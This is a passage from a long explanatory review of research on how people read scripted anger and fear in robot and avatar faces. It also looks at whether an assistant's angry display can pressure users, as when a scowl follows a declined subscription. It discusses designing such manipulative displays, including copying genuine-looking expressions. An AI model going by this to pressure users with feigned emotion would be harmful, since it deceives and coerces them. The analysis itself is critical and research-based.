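The hit rate for fear is 60 per cent. Observers answered "fear" 70 times and were right 60 times, so 86 per cent of their "fear" answers were correct. The unbiased hit rate multiplies the two:

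0.60 × 0.86 = 0.51, or 51 per cent

The correction is useful because people can raise their hit rate by overusing a label. Someone who answered "fear" to all 200 faces would have a 100 per cent hit rate for fear. But only half of those answers would be right, so the unbiased hit rate would be 50 per cent.

Lazzeri and colleagues published enough detail to calculate unbiased hit rates for the live robot, excluding happiness, which they dropped because a faulty motor spoiled the smile. Eight of the 15 participants recognised fear, but three saw fear in the surprised face and one saw it in the angry face. Eight of the 12 "fear" answers were therefore correct, which lowers the hit rate from 53 per cent to an unbiased 36 per cent. Five participants recognised anger, but three saw anger in the disgusted face, which lowers the rate from 33 per cent to 21 per cent.

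A designer who wants to know whether users will see the scowl as anger needs the plain hit rate. The share of "anger" answers that are correct matters more for accidental misreadings, such as when a user thinks an assistant is angry but its script specified something else.

### How the list of answers affects the score

Most of these tests are forced choice, which tends to inflate scores. Broekens and colleagues argue that people will quickly label a face with only a hint of joy as joyful if the only alternatives are surprise, anger, sadness, disgust and fear, so they asked for ratings.

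The answers people gave to FACE show how much a short list of labels could raise the hit rate. Of the ten people who did not recognise the live robot's anger, three chose contempt, two chose pain and one chose pride, none of which is on the usual list of six labels. With only that list, these six people would have had to choose something else, and if they had all chosen anger, the hit rate would have risen from 33 to 73 per cent. For fear, two people chose embarrassment and one did not know, so a short list could have raised the rate from 53 to 73 per cent. These are upper limits, because some of these people would surely have picked another wrong answer.

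Letting people name the emotion in their own words, instead of choosing from a list, should lower scores for scripted faces, as it does for photographs of human faces. The closest any of these studies came to this was FACSGen's test, in which Roesch and colleagues left blank fields for other emotions but analysed only the six they had listed. None of the teams showed people the same scripted faces with and without a list, so nobody knows how much the scores would fall.

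Users of a product interpret an assistant's expression without a list of labels to choose from. Someone who declines a subscription and sees the assistant scowl might think "annoyed", "disappointed" or "broken", or might not name the expression at all. A test with six labels would make most of these reactions look more definite than they are.

### Intensity and movement

Stronger expressions are easier to recognise, up to a point. In Durupinar and Kim's study, accuracy across all emotions rose by 17 percentage points from the weakest level to the next, and by another 10 points to the middle level. The fourth level added only 5 points, and the maximum added nothing.

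Van Haeringen and colleagues showed every expression at 75 and at 25 per cent intensity. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness were considerably harder to recognise at 25 per cent, while scores for enjoyment and surprise fell by only about one point each. A company may well prefer a subtle scowl because a stronger one would look ridiculous on an assistant. Scores for the stronger expressions would then overstate how many customers recognise the anger.

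Expressions also look weaker from farther away or from the side. Broekens and colleagues found that moving a figure from one metre away to three reduced the perceived strength of the intended emotion by about 9 per cent. Turning the figure side-on reduced the perceived strength by nearly a fifth, and made anger and fear in particular look less natural. An assistant on a phone usually faces its user, so these findings apply mostly to robots and to characters in virtual worlds.

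It is less clear whether movement itself helps. Van Haeringen and colleagues cite research in which people recognised moving expressions more easily than still ones. Broekens and colleagues describe two studies of artificial faces in which movement made little or no difference, though they doubt the tests were realistic enough to be conclusive. People read FACE's expressions better live than in photographs, but the live robot was also physically present and was shown last, so movement may not explain the difference.

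### Voice and context

Voice can make a much bigger difference than movement, at least for anger. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues (2025) tested two realistic animated children, a boy called Emory and a girl called Amelia. The researchers intend such figures for training people who interview abused children. Software generated the facial movements from a recording of the child's speech. Half of the 70 participants saw the clips with sound and half without, and all of them rated on a five-point scale how strongly the child expressed each of five emotions.

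Emory's angry clip scored 3.83 for anger with sound and 1.43 without it, close to the bottom of the scale. Amelia's score fell from 3.11 to 2.17. Participants often mistook the silent anger for sadness. Removing the sound had little effect on the sadness scores of the sad clips, which went from 4.11 to 4.09 for Amelia and from 3.63 to 3.34 for Emory.

The sound included words as well as tone of voice. In the angry clip, the child complains of being blamed unfairly, so participants could have worked out the emotion from the words alone. The result also depends on the software. The researchers had already set it to exaggerate because its normal expressions were too subtle for short clips, yet the face alone still did not look angry. FACSHuman's silent anger scored 96 per cent, so faces can express anger without sound. But a company that animates its assistant from the audio and tests it only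 with the sound on might not notice that customers with muted phones see a sad face.

Even people who heard Amelia's angry speech gave her a higher score for sadness (3.71) than for anger. Salehi and colleagues partly attribute this to her soft features and high voice. They didn't try to make either child look afraid, so their study doesn't show how much a voice would help people recognize fear.

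Evidence is mixed on whether context helps people read expressions correctly. Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026), in *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, cite work by Bennett and colleagues, who found that people recognised a robot's expressions more accurately when these fitted the emotional situation. Broekens and colleagues mention a study in which written context made no difference to how people labelled extreme still expressions. The two findings may be compatible, because context can help less when an expression is extreme and people choose from a short list of answers than when the expression is faint, such as a slight scowl after a refused offer.

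Fujii and colleagues studied Nikola in conversation, which is closer to how people would encounter an assistant. Fourteen Japanese speakers chatted with it for about five minutes at a time while a language model chose its expressions from a database of 676. Afterwards they watched the recording and judged whether each expression seemed strange in context and whether it felt familiar. The study gives no recognition rate for anger or fear because participants did not say which emotion they saw. Most expressions were also neutral or positive, since the conversations were friendly.

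Between half a second and a second after the command for an expression that they later judged normal, participants typically spent under 8 per cent of the time looking at Nikola's mouth. For expressions that they judged strange, the figure was under 2 per cent. People can notice a mouth without looking straight at it, but in conversation they may therefore often miss the stretched or tightened lips that help to tell fear from anger. Someone studying a photograph with no time limit has a much better chance of seeing them.

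### Differences between observers

These tests leave out some of the people who use AI assistants, for reasons that make sense in an experiment. Van Haeringen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being autistic. Lazzeri and colleagues accepted only people with middling levels of anxiety, because earlier studies had found that very anxious people tend to see fear in ambiguous faces.

Older participants in the Dutch test recognised anger less often than younger ones, but age had no clear effect on recognising fear. People's opinion of their own skill at reading emotions did not predict how well they did. In Durupinar and Kim's study, women were about 3 percentage points more accurate than men across all emotions.

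Durupinar and Kim found no overall difference in how accurately people read Black and White figures, or male and female ones. They also found that people were no more likely to mistakenly see anger in Black or male figures. People did mistakenly see anger in children more often than in adults. However, the study had only one figure for each combination of race, gender and age, so a quirk of a single face could produce or hide a difference between groups.

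Culture could matter more, though no study here gives the percentage of people in each country who correctly read a scripted expression of anger or fear. Lazzeri and colleagues describe an online survey about the android Geminoid F in which Asian participants agreed less about its expressions than Americans and Europeans did. The suggested reason is that Japanese people look more at the eyes, and the android could hardly move the area around its eyes.

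Diel, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions*, showed videos of the android Nikola to 120 Japanese and 120 German participants, who rated how well various emotion labels fitted each of 22 expressions. The expressions did not include anger or fear, and the nearest were hatred and "appal", meaning horrified shock. Both groups rated "appal" highest for the appalled face. For the hateful face, the Japanese group rated hatred highest, but the German group rated scorn higher than hatred.

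In each country, the intended emotion scored above the average of the others for 15 of the 22 expressions. An expression can pass this lenient test even if several wrong labels score higher, so Diel and colleagues also checked which label came first. When Nikola was supposed to look confused, Japanese participants rated hatred highest and German participants rated suspicion highest. An assistant scripted to show that it had not understood a question could therefore look hostile to some users.

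## Reading a face as angry and believing that anyone is angry

Someone who sees a chatbot's animated face scowl could make any of three judgements. The first is that the face looks angry, which they might also think of a mask or an emoji. The second is that the assistant is angry, which attributes a state to whatever is behind the face. The third is that the assistant really is angry, and with them. Theatre audiences easily keep these judgements apart. They see an angry face and believe that the character is angry, but they know that the actor probably isn't and that nobody on stage is angry with them.

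Recognition tests mostly measure whether people read a face as angry, not whether they believe anyone is angry. A participant who picks "anger" for a photograph of the android Nikola has matched a picture to a word, and may be sure that the android feels nothing. A customer who gives in because an assistant seems displeased has also judged that the assistant is displeased.

The emotion people read in a human face can also differ from what the person feels. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) includes a cropped photograph of a woman with furrowed brows, eyes squeezed tight and mouth wide open. She looks terrified. The full photograph shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

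### How much a human scowl reveals

People learn to read faces from other people, so it matters how much a human scowl reveals about anger. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial expression must meet before observers can safely infer an emotion from it. For scowling, reliability means angry people usually scowl, and specificity means people who are not angry rarely do. Generalisability means both hold across studies, situations and cultures. Validity means the people researchers count as angry really are angry.

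People do not reliably scowl when they are angry. The review drew on a meta-analysis that combined 47 studies of about 3,600 people in total. Depending on the emotion, people made the expected face in 15 to 25 per cent of emotional episodes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett puts the figure for scowling in anger at about 25 per cent. The rest of the time, angry people might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

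Researchers know less about specificity, because most studies did not report how often people made the expected face without feeling the emotion. It is also doubtful that the findings generalise. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took the standard frightened face as a threat.

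Validity is the hardest criterion to test because nobody has an independent measure of anger. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Researchers therefore rely on what people say they feel, or on assumptions about what a situation should make people feel. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and put it out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that they were angry. Years later, one of the researchers and his team decided that such movements were a sign of general distress.

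The 25 per cent figure is also easy to misread. It describes how often angry people scowl, whereas an observer wants to know how often scowling people are angry. Suppose that someone is angry in 10 per cent of moments, and scowls in 5 per cent of the others. Both numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 moments:

| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not angry | 45 | 855 | 900 |
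| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

This person scowls in 70 moments and is angry in 25 of them, so a scowl means anger only 36 per cent of the time. The scowl is still informative, because an observer who couldn't see the face would put the chance of anger at only 10 per cent. Seeing no scowl lowers that chance only to 8 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the situation. Suppose somebody has just insulted this person, and people are angry half the time after such an insult. At the same scowling rates, 1,000 such moments would contain 125 angry scowls and 25 others, so 83 per cent of the scowls would be angry ones. People are therefore often right to see anger in a scowl that follows an insult or a rejection. A designer who makes an assistant scowl just after a user declines an offer takes advantage of what users have learned from such scowls.

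### Actors' portrayals of anger and fear

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) tested whether actors follow the standard expressions. Actors might be expected to do so more closely than other people, because their job is to make emotions visible. The study used 604 photographs from two books for which 155 actors had performed short scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Online participants rated the scenarios on 13 emotions without seeing the faces, and the researchers used these ratings to decide which emotion each scenario was about. Certified coders then recorded the action units in each photograph.

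The researchers compared each face with the standard expression for its emotion using a match score:

match = 2 × number of shared action units ÷ total number of action units in the two expressions

Identical expressions score 1. In a hypothetical case, an actor plays fear with raised brows, lifted eyelids and parted lips (1+2+5+25). This expression shares three units with the seven-unit recipe for fear that Nikola's designers used, so it scores 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. The researchers counted scores of 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate.

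Anger scored below that range. The actors scowled in only about 30 per cent of their angry portrayals, and about half of their scowls came from scenarios about something else. But only 21 per cent of the scenarios were about anger, so a portrayal with a scowl was still a good deal more likely than average to be an angry one. Anger's expression had the highest specificity of the nine for which the researchers could measure it.

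The result for fear was more favourable to the standard expressions. Its median match score was 0.44, and its reliability and specificity were moderate, as they were for happiness and surprise. The researchers also used a computer to group the scenarios by their emotional ratings, without specifying the emotions in advance. The actors' faces were at least moderately alike in 34 groups, and in only one of these did they resemble the standard expression of a single emotion, fear.

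There are two reasons for caution about this. First, the movements common to that group were raised brows and parted lips, which fear shares with surprise. Second, people who are really afraid seem to match the expected expression less closely than actors do. According to Barrett and colleagues, an early version of the meta-analysis found that fear was the only emotion tested for which people did not make the expected expression more often than chance.

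Le Mau and colleagues also studied how people interpret the faces by having some participants rate each face alone and others rate it with its scenario. Ratings of the two together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The scenario mattered more than the face overall, and for every emotion except anger. If the same holds for assistants, a scowl could change how a user understands a situation, while users would mostly rely on the situation to interpret other expressions.

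The study was limited to still photographs of actors working in North America, some of whom participants may have recognised. Because actors perform for an audience, even a very consistent result would have shown how actors depict anger rather than how angry people look.

### The reply from basic emotion theorists

Basic emotion theorists hold that emotions such as anger and fear evolved with characteristic expressions, but they accept that angry people don't always scowl. People hide their anger at work, and cultures differ in when and how people show it. The theorists treat these influences as changing the expression while being separate from the emotion. The actor study counts against this explanation, because an actor has less reason to hide a character's anger from the camera than an employee has to hide anger from a manager. It doesn't rule the explanation out, since some of the characters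 may have been hiding their anger too.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, concluded that the six emotions they examined do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Averaged across the six, people showed the full expected expression in about 13 per cent of cases, and a full or partial one in 23 per cent. This difference helps explain why summaries give different rates. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expression was 0.30.

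A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology.

Both sides are partly right, because they are using different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected. But squaring it gives 0.09, so the strength of the emotion accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the strength of the expression. That may be enough to support a general theory of emotion, but it is far too little to tell from someone's face whether they are angry.

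Basic emotion theorists have also widened their theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they say researchers should also study gaze, voice, touch and movements of the head and body. Anger and fear are not usually among these emotions. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists both as classic examples of emotions with a facial expression, and jealousy and envy as examples of emotions without one.

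Researchers still disagree about how much variation is compatible with the idea of a standard expression. Barrett notes that people may see a scowl as sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone. She asks how many meanings one face can have, and how many faces one emotion can have, before that idea no longer holds. Her opponents attribute the variation to other influences on a standard expression. Barrett thinks that there may be no standard expression underneath, and that a movement gets its meaning from everything around it.

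### Why posed faces are easier to label

Observers are good at recognizing anger in pictures of scowls, even though angry people scowl inconsistently. This is because most of these pictures show people or machines making the face that observers already associate with anger.

*Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) compared posed and spontaneous expressions from the same people. The researchers filmed 40 Dutch volunteers retelling events that had made them feel each of eight emotions. The volunteers then posed each emotion, without speaking, as they would show it to someone they knew. Each volunteer picked out the few seconds that best represented each expression. The researchers removed the sound and showed the clips to 470 Dutch viewers, who chose from eight labels, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of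 the time.

| Emotion | Posed | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 36.6% | 17.1% |
| Fear | 28.2% | 15.6% |

Viewers did not reliably do better than chance at recognising spontaneous anger or fear. The researchers found the same overall gap between posed and spontaneous expressions in China, where Chinese viewers correctly labelled 40 per cent of posed expressions on Chinese faces but only 19 per cent of spontaneous ones. A third study, in which 1,500 Dutch and Chinese viewers judged faces from both countries, found the same pattern.

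The comparison probably exaggerates how hard real anger is to see. The Dutch volunteers rated their emotions at an average of 5.6 out of 10 while retelling the events, compared with 8 at the time, and they were using their mouths to talk. Cong and colleagues also point out that "correct" means different things in the two conditions. Viewers of a posed face have to name the emotion the person was trying to show, while viewers of a spontaneous face have to name what the person felt, which is harder without context.

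The standard expressions go back to Charles Darwin. According to Barrett and colleagues, he stipulated them, inspired by drawings and photographs, rather than discovering them by observing emotional people. They have since become a stereotype shared by posers and viewers. When researchers asked students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to pose anger and fear, the students' expressions resembled the standard ones more than spontaneous expressions do.

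The stereotype is stronger in some places than in others. In an older study, members of the remote Fore people of Papua New Guinea posed the emotions described in short stories. American students recognised the anger 51 per cent of the time but the fear only 18 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among the six labels. A scripted face is based directly on the stereotype, so it can be easier to label than a furious person's face, at least for users who share it.

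### Recognisable faces that look fake

An expression can be easy to label without being convincing. In *Perceived emotion genuineness*, Dawel, Wright and colleagues collected ratings of how genuine the expressions looked in 558 photographs of faces, including angry and fearful ones. Ratings ran from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine), with 0 for "don't know". People can label the expressions in the Ekman faces and the Radboud faces, two of the most widely used collections, but they typically saw them as not genuine. Much of what researchers know about emotion recognition comes from pictures like these.

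People are also not especially good at judging whether an expression is genuine. In the only published collection of photographs whose subjects reported what they felt, viewers' impressions often did not match those reports. However, Namba and colleagues (2018) cite research in which adults could tell genuine expressions of happiness, sadness and fear from posed ones. These findings are compatible, because viewers can do better than chance across a set of faces and still misjudge many of them.

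A manipulative designer only needs the display to look genuine. Dawel and colleagues list 143 photographs of people reacting to real events that viewers also saw as genuine. A company could copy the facial movements in these photographs instead of using the standard recipe. People might then recognise the emotion less often, since participants in the Dutch and Chinese studies found spontaneous expressions harder to label. In that case, a test that only measures whether people can name the emotion would give the standard scowl a higher score, even though it is less believable.

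These ratings cover photographs of people. When the face belongs to a machine, a viewer may find an animated scowl lifelike, in the sense that a person could have made it, while being certain that no one is angry. A single scale from fake to genuine would mix up those two opinions.

### What a scripted scowl tells the user

Software can be far more consistent than any human face. Suppose an assistant scowls every time a user declines an offer and at no other time. Its scowl is then a perfectly reliable and specific sign of the refusal, not of anger. The user already knows they refused, so all they can learn from the scowl is that someone at the company decided a refusal should trigger it.

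The assistant's scowl is not evidence either way about whether the program feels anger. In the invented example above, a person scowls in 25 per cent of angry moments and 5 per cent of others. A scowl is therefore five times as likely when the person is angry, which makes it evidence of anger. The assistant's scowl follows the refusal whether or not the program feels anything, so it is equally likely in either case.

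Users may not reason this way. A colleague who scowled at every refusal would give people good reason to think refusals made him angry, and someone who reasons the same way about an assistant may be convinced by its perfect consistency. A robot face that follows a language model's hidden states is slightly different, because it does reflect something inside the program, namely the tone of the reply. But a program can produce an unpleasant reply without feeling anything unpleasant.

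People also infer more from a face than the name of an emotion. Psychologists call a judgement about a situation an "appraisal", such as whether it is sudden, blocks a goal or is within one's power to deal with. Scherer, Mortillaro and colleagues (2018), in *Appraisal-Driven Facial Actions as Building Blocks for Emotion Inference*, propose that each appraisal moves particular parts of the face, and that observers can infer the appraisals from the movements.

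They predict lowered brows, lifted or tightened eyelids and tightened lips for someone who faces a problem and feels able to control it. This is close to the usual combination for anger. For someone who feels powerless, one of their predictions is raised brows, lifted eyelids, stretched lips and a dropped jaw, which is most of the combination for fear. An angry face might therefore suggest that someone faces an obstacle they can do something about, and a frightened face that something is happening that they can't stop.

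Researchers at the University of Geneva tested such inferences with FACSGen, the face-making software described earlier. In the first of three experiments, 57 students watched two-second clips of animated faces that moved a single action unit or made a complete expression. About half rated how much the person might have felt each of six emotions. The others imagined the event behind the expression and rated, for example, how unexpected or unpleasant it was and whether the person could control it. Across the three experiments, participants could infer the intended emotions and appraisals of the event from the artificial movements.

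The experimenter had told the students that the clips were recordings of real people converted into animated faces. The students' ratings therefore show what people infer from synthetic movements when they believe that a person made them. People who know that a program is moving the face might infer much less from the same expression.

In an earlier pilot study by the same group, 15 judges tended to rate faces as good or bad overall, so faces they saw as powerful also struck them as pleasant. After the researchers removed this effect statistically, most of the predicted links between facial movements and appraisals remained, but only a few combinations of movements were linked to only one appraisal. This counts against the idea that a user could read a message as precise as "you are in my way" from a scowl alone.

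Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe a stronger theory, that observers infer the appraisals first and only then choose an emotion word. The 2018 experiments do not show whether that order is correct, as their report states. If the theory is right, a user could sense that their refusal had caused a problem without thinking the word "anger".

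Neither theory includes a facial movement that means "it's your fault". The Geneva researchers asked participants whether another person had caused the event, but they didn't predict which action units would show this judgement because they thought the face was unlikely to react to it. Users probably have to work out whom a scowl is aimed at from its timing and from what the assistant says. If the scowl appears half a second after they press "No thanks", the obvious inference is that it is aimed at them.

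## How a displayed emotion can change another person's decision

Suppose the user in the subscription example has said no and reads the assistant's scowl as anger aimed at them. Psychologists describe two ways the scowl might change their answer. Through inference, the user works something out from the scowl, such as what the other side wants or will do next, and adjusts to it. Through affective reaction, the scowl makes the user feel something, such as anger or fear, and the feeling changes what they do.

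The two routes can have opposite effects. A seller who infers that an angry buyer is about to walk away will probably lower the price, while a seller who becomes angry too may refuse to.

### What anger tells a negotiator

Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, tested these two predictions against each other. In the first experiment, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam thought they were selling mobile phones to another student over a computer link, but the buyer was a program. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students read a note about the buyer's intentions, which in some groups described the buyer as angry or happy.

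In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004), students conceded more to an angry buyer than to a happy one, which fits inference rather than contagion. In a second experiment, people used the buyer's emotion to estimate the buyer's limit, the worst deal the buyer would accept.

A buyer's anger can change a seller's decision without making the seller feel anything, as an invented example shows. Phones cost the seller $100 each, and the most the buyer can pay is either $140 or $125. If the seller asks for more than the buyer can pay, the deal fails. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the buyer can pay $140. Asking for $140 then brings an average profit of $28, compared with a certain $25 from asking for $125. If the buyer's anger lowers that chance to 50 per cent, the average profit from asking for $140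 falls to $20, so the seller does better to ask for $125.

The effect disappeared when the buyer was already making large concessions, presumably because people could tell from the offers that the buyer had room to concede. In a third experiment, angry messages made people afraid, so emotional reactions also contributed.

These results transfer poorly to a scowling assistant. The Amsterdam students believed that the buyer did not know they could see the notes, so they had no reason to suspect a bluff. The company gave the assistant a face for users to see, so users have good reason to suspect that the scowl is a bluff.

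A subscription also leaves the user much less to infer, because the price is posted and a user who refuses usually keeps what they had before. The user can't learn from the assistant's anger how much the company will concede if it won't concede anything. But the anger could still suggest that refusing will have bad consequences, for example that the assistant will become less helpful, and a user who believed that might pay.

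### Computer agents that look angry

In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) ran a similar phone sale with 150 students who knew they were facing a computer agent. The students negotiated the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to them, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100. Without a deal they got nothing. The agent's scripted offers rose from 110 points to 285 over six rounds.

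The agent acted angry, happy or neutral, either in writing or with an animated face. It reacted three seconds after the student's offer in rounds one, three and five, however good the offer was. One written message was "I am starting to get really angry".

Afterwards the students rated how angry, irritated and bad-tempered they believed the agent was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.09 for the angry face and 3.80 for the neutral face. This goes further than a labelling test because the questions were about the agent's state, not its appearance, though students may have answered as they would about a character in a film. The students also thought the agent's emotions were directed more at their offers than at them personally. De Melo and colleagues cite research on human negotiators in which emotions had this effect only when directed at the offer.

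The researchers measured concessions by how many fewer points a student demanded in the last round than in the first:

| Agent | In writing | With a face | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 180 | 128 | 151 |
| Neutral | 111 | 91 | 100 |
| Happy | 44 | 55 | 48 |

Students conceded significantly more to angry agents than to happy ones (p < .01). But for a company, the alternative to an angry face is a neutral one, so comparing those two is more useful. The p-value for that comparison was .159, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 16 times in 100 even if anger made no difference. The gap between neutral and happy agents was just as uncertain. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether anger raised concessions, happiness lowered them, or both.

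Whether the agent used writing or a face also made no significant difference. Written anger drew a larger average concession than facial anger, so this experiment gives no evidence that a company would gain by adding a scowl to an assistant that can already write angry messages.

The effect of the angry face alone can be estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. The angry face drew 37 more points than the neutral face, which is less than a single $5 step in the price of the phones. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 35 points fewer to 110 points more. Cohen's d is about 0.3. The researchers would have needed about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, but they had 23 and 25, so the result is weak evidence either for or against an effect.

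De Melo and colleagues excluded 24 students who had reached a deal before round six. Van Kleef had excluded ten for the same reason, that people who settle early usually don't take the task seriously, and reported that keeping them in did not change the pattern of results. De Melo and colleagues report no such check, and their exclusions were uneven. Every group started with 24 to 27 students, but only 16 remained in the happy-face group, compared with 23 in the angry-face group, so at least eight people settled early with the happy face and at most four with the angry one. Dropping them may have made the groups less comparable. It also removes anyone who gave in to an angry face in round two, and a study of pressure should count that behaviour.

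*The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2012) reports a second experiment with a similar result. In it, 204 people recruited online imagined selling phones to an animated man called David. They read that they had opened with an ambitious offer, watched a video of David's reaction and said what they would offer next. They recognised his anger more clearly than the students had recognised the earlier agent's, rating the angry face 4.51 for anger and the neutral one 1.93. Yet they conceded only 41 more points to the angry face than to the neutral one, and the researchers reported a reliable difference in concessions only between anger and joy.

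People can therefore read an angry face correctly even when the face has no demonstrated effect of its own. The two estimates, 37 and 41 points, are close enough that together they make a small real effect more plausible than either does alone, but nobody actually negotiated in the second experiment.

The 2012 experiment also examined what participants inferred from David's face. In what the researchers call reverse appraisal, people infer from an expression how the other side sees the situation, as in the Geneva experiments, and use that to predict what it will do. Participants thought an angry David blamed them more than a neutral one did (5.17 against 3.61 on a seven-point scale) and was more likely to break off the negotiation (4.46 against 3.12).

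They drew much the same conclusions from a sad David, rating him 4.71 for blaming them and 4.41 for being likely to leave. But they conceded an average of 77 points to him, compared with 97 to the neutral David, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Apparently, people don't concede just because they infer that the other side is unhappy and may leave.

If people respond to what they infer from an expression, the face may not be essential. In earlier experiments with a different game, de Melo and colleagues got the same effects when they replaced the agent's expressions with sentences about how it saw the outcome and whom it blamed.

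A company can also lose goodwill if its assistant displays anger. People rated the angry David as less cooperative than the neutral one, and were less willing to negotiate with him again than with the joyful one. De Melo and colleagues cite research in which powerful negotiators did not lower their demands for an angry opponent. A user who can close the app or switch to a competitor is in a fairly strong position.

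### When anger makes people less willing

The effect of anger also depends on what people are bargaining over. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) asked people to imagine that an earthquake had cut off their town. They had to divide packages of medicine, water, food and money with another family. A program played the other family, and its drawn face looked angry or sad at set points. The researchers do not say whether participants knew that the other family was a program.

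Before the negotiation, participants said how they felt about giving up the medicine, which both families needed for a sick baby. The researchers counted the medicine as sacred to anyone who answered that giving it up should not happen, however great the benefits. In the first experiment, with 332 online workers, people who did not hold the medicine sacred gave up more of it when they saw the angry face than when they saw the sad one, an average of 0.48 packages against 0.24 (p = .058). People who did hold it sacred gave up less when they saw the angry face, an average of 0.03 packages against 0.40 for the sad one (p = .011).

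That experiment had no neutral face, so the researchers added one in a second experiment with 72 students. On sacred items, the angry face drew smaller concessions than the sad face, but not reliably smaller than the neutral face. Anger therefore did not help, but the experiment did not show that it reduced concessions. On other items, the angry face drew an average concession of 0.43 packages, compared with 0.13 for the neutral face (p = .051). This result just misses the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance, and it is the closest any of these negotiation experiments comes to showing that an angry face wins concessions by itself.

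Participants could send expressions back. In the first experiment, people who held the medicine sacred answered the angry face with more anger than other participants did, which looks more like an emotional reaction than a calculated one. Nobody in the second experiment held money sacred, so an assistant's angry face about a subscription fee would not normally provoke this response. An angry face might provoke it if the assistant were pressing a user for something they refuse to trade, such as photographs of their children.

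*Persuaded by the Machine* (Harjunen, Spapé and colleagues, 2018) gives clearer evidence that anger can backfire. The study analysed the decisions of 56 students who wore virtual-reality headsets and played the ultimatum game with eight virtual characters. In each round, a character made an angry, neutral or happy face and then proposed how to split €20. If the student accepted, both got their share, and if the student refused, neither got anything. The students' decisions affected their real pay.

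The students accepted offers less often after an angry face than after a neutral one, and the effect was strongest for fair or generous offers. For fair offers, the odds of acceptance were up to 4.8 times as high when the character did not look angry. For example, if people accept 95 per cent of fair offers from a neutral face, a difference of that size would mean they accept about 80 per cent from an angry one. The researchers suggest that the students were retaliating and were willing to lose money to punish a character that looked angry.

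The article's planned comparisons tested the smiling and neutral faces each against the angry face, but not against each other. They show that anger made people less willing to accept offers, but not whether a smile made them more willing than a neutral face did. The abstract nevertheless emphasises that smiles made people accept unfair offers.

Harjunen and colleagues also tested touch, using a glove that squeezed the student's hand as the character reached out. The squeeze raised the odds of accepting a very unfair offer by about 20 per cent. The increase was about 50 per cent among people who are not very sensitive to injustice, while those who are very sensitive to it showed no such effect. An average can therefore understate how easily some people are influenced.

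The students' heartbeats slowed slightly more after unfair offers than after fair ones, but the character's expression, angry or otherwise, made no detectable difference to this. The heartbeat recordings were also poor predictors of who would accept, so they don't rule out another kind of emotional reaction.

Harjunen and colleagues cite another experiment, by Ravaja and colleagues, in which people cooperated less with computer-controlled characters that looked angry than with ones that looked sad, joyful or neutral. Together with the negotiation studies, these results give a mixed picture of how an angry face compares with a neutral one:

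| Experiment | Angry face | Neutral face | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sale (de Melo and colleagues, 2011) | 128 points conceded | 91 points conceded | No; p = .159 with writing included |
| Imagined phone sale (de Melo and colleagues, 2012) | 138 points conceded | 97 points conceded | None reported |
| Ordinary aid items (Dehghani and colleagues) | 0.43 packages conceded | 0.13 packages conceded | Borderline; p = .051 |
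| Sacred aid items (Dehghani and colleagues) | 0.17 packages conceded | 0.24 packages conceded | No |
| Ultimatum game (Harjunen and colleagues) | Fewer offers accepted | More offers accepted | Yes; p below .001 |

In the only clear difference in the table, anger made people less compliant. Timing may partly explain the contrast between the phone sale and the ultimatum game. In the phone sale, the agent looked angry after the student made an offer, so its anger seemed to be a reaction to that offer. In the ultimatum game, the character looked angry before it had proposed anything, and its expression was unrelated to anything the student had done. The student could also punish the character immediately by refusing its proposal.

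The subscription case has features of both. The scowl follows the user's refusal, so the user can see a reason for it. But the user can punish the company by refusing again, and unlike a student in the ultimatum game, they save money by doing so.

### Whether people catch a machine's anger

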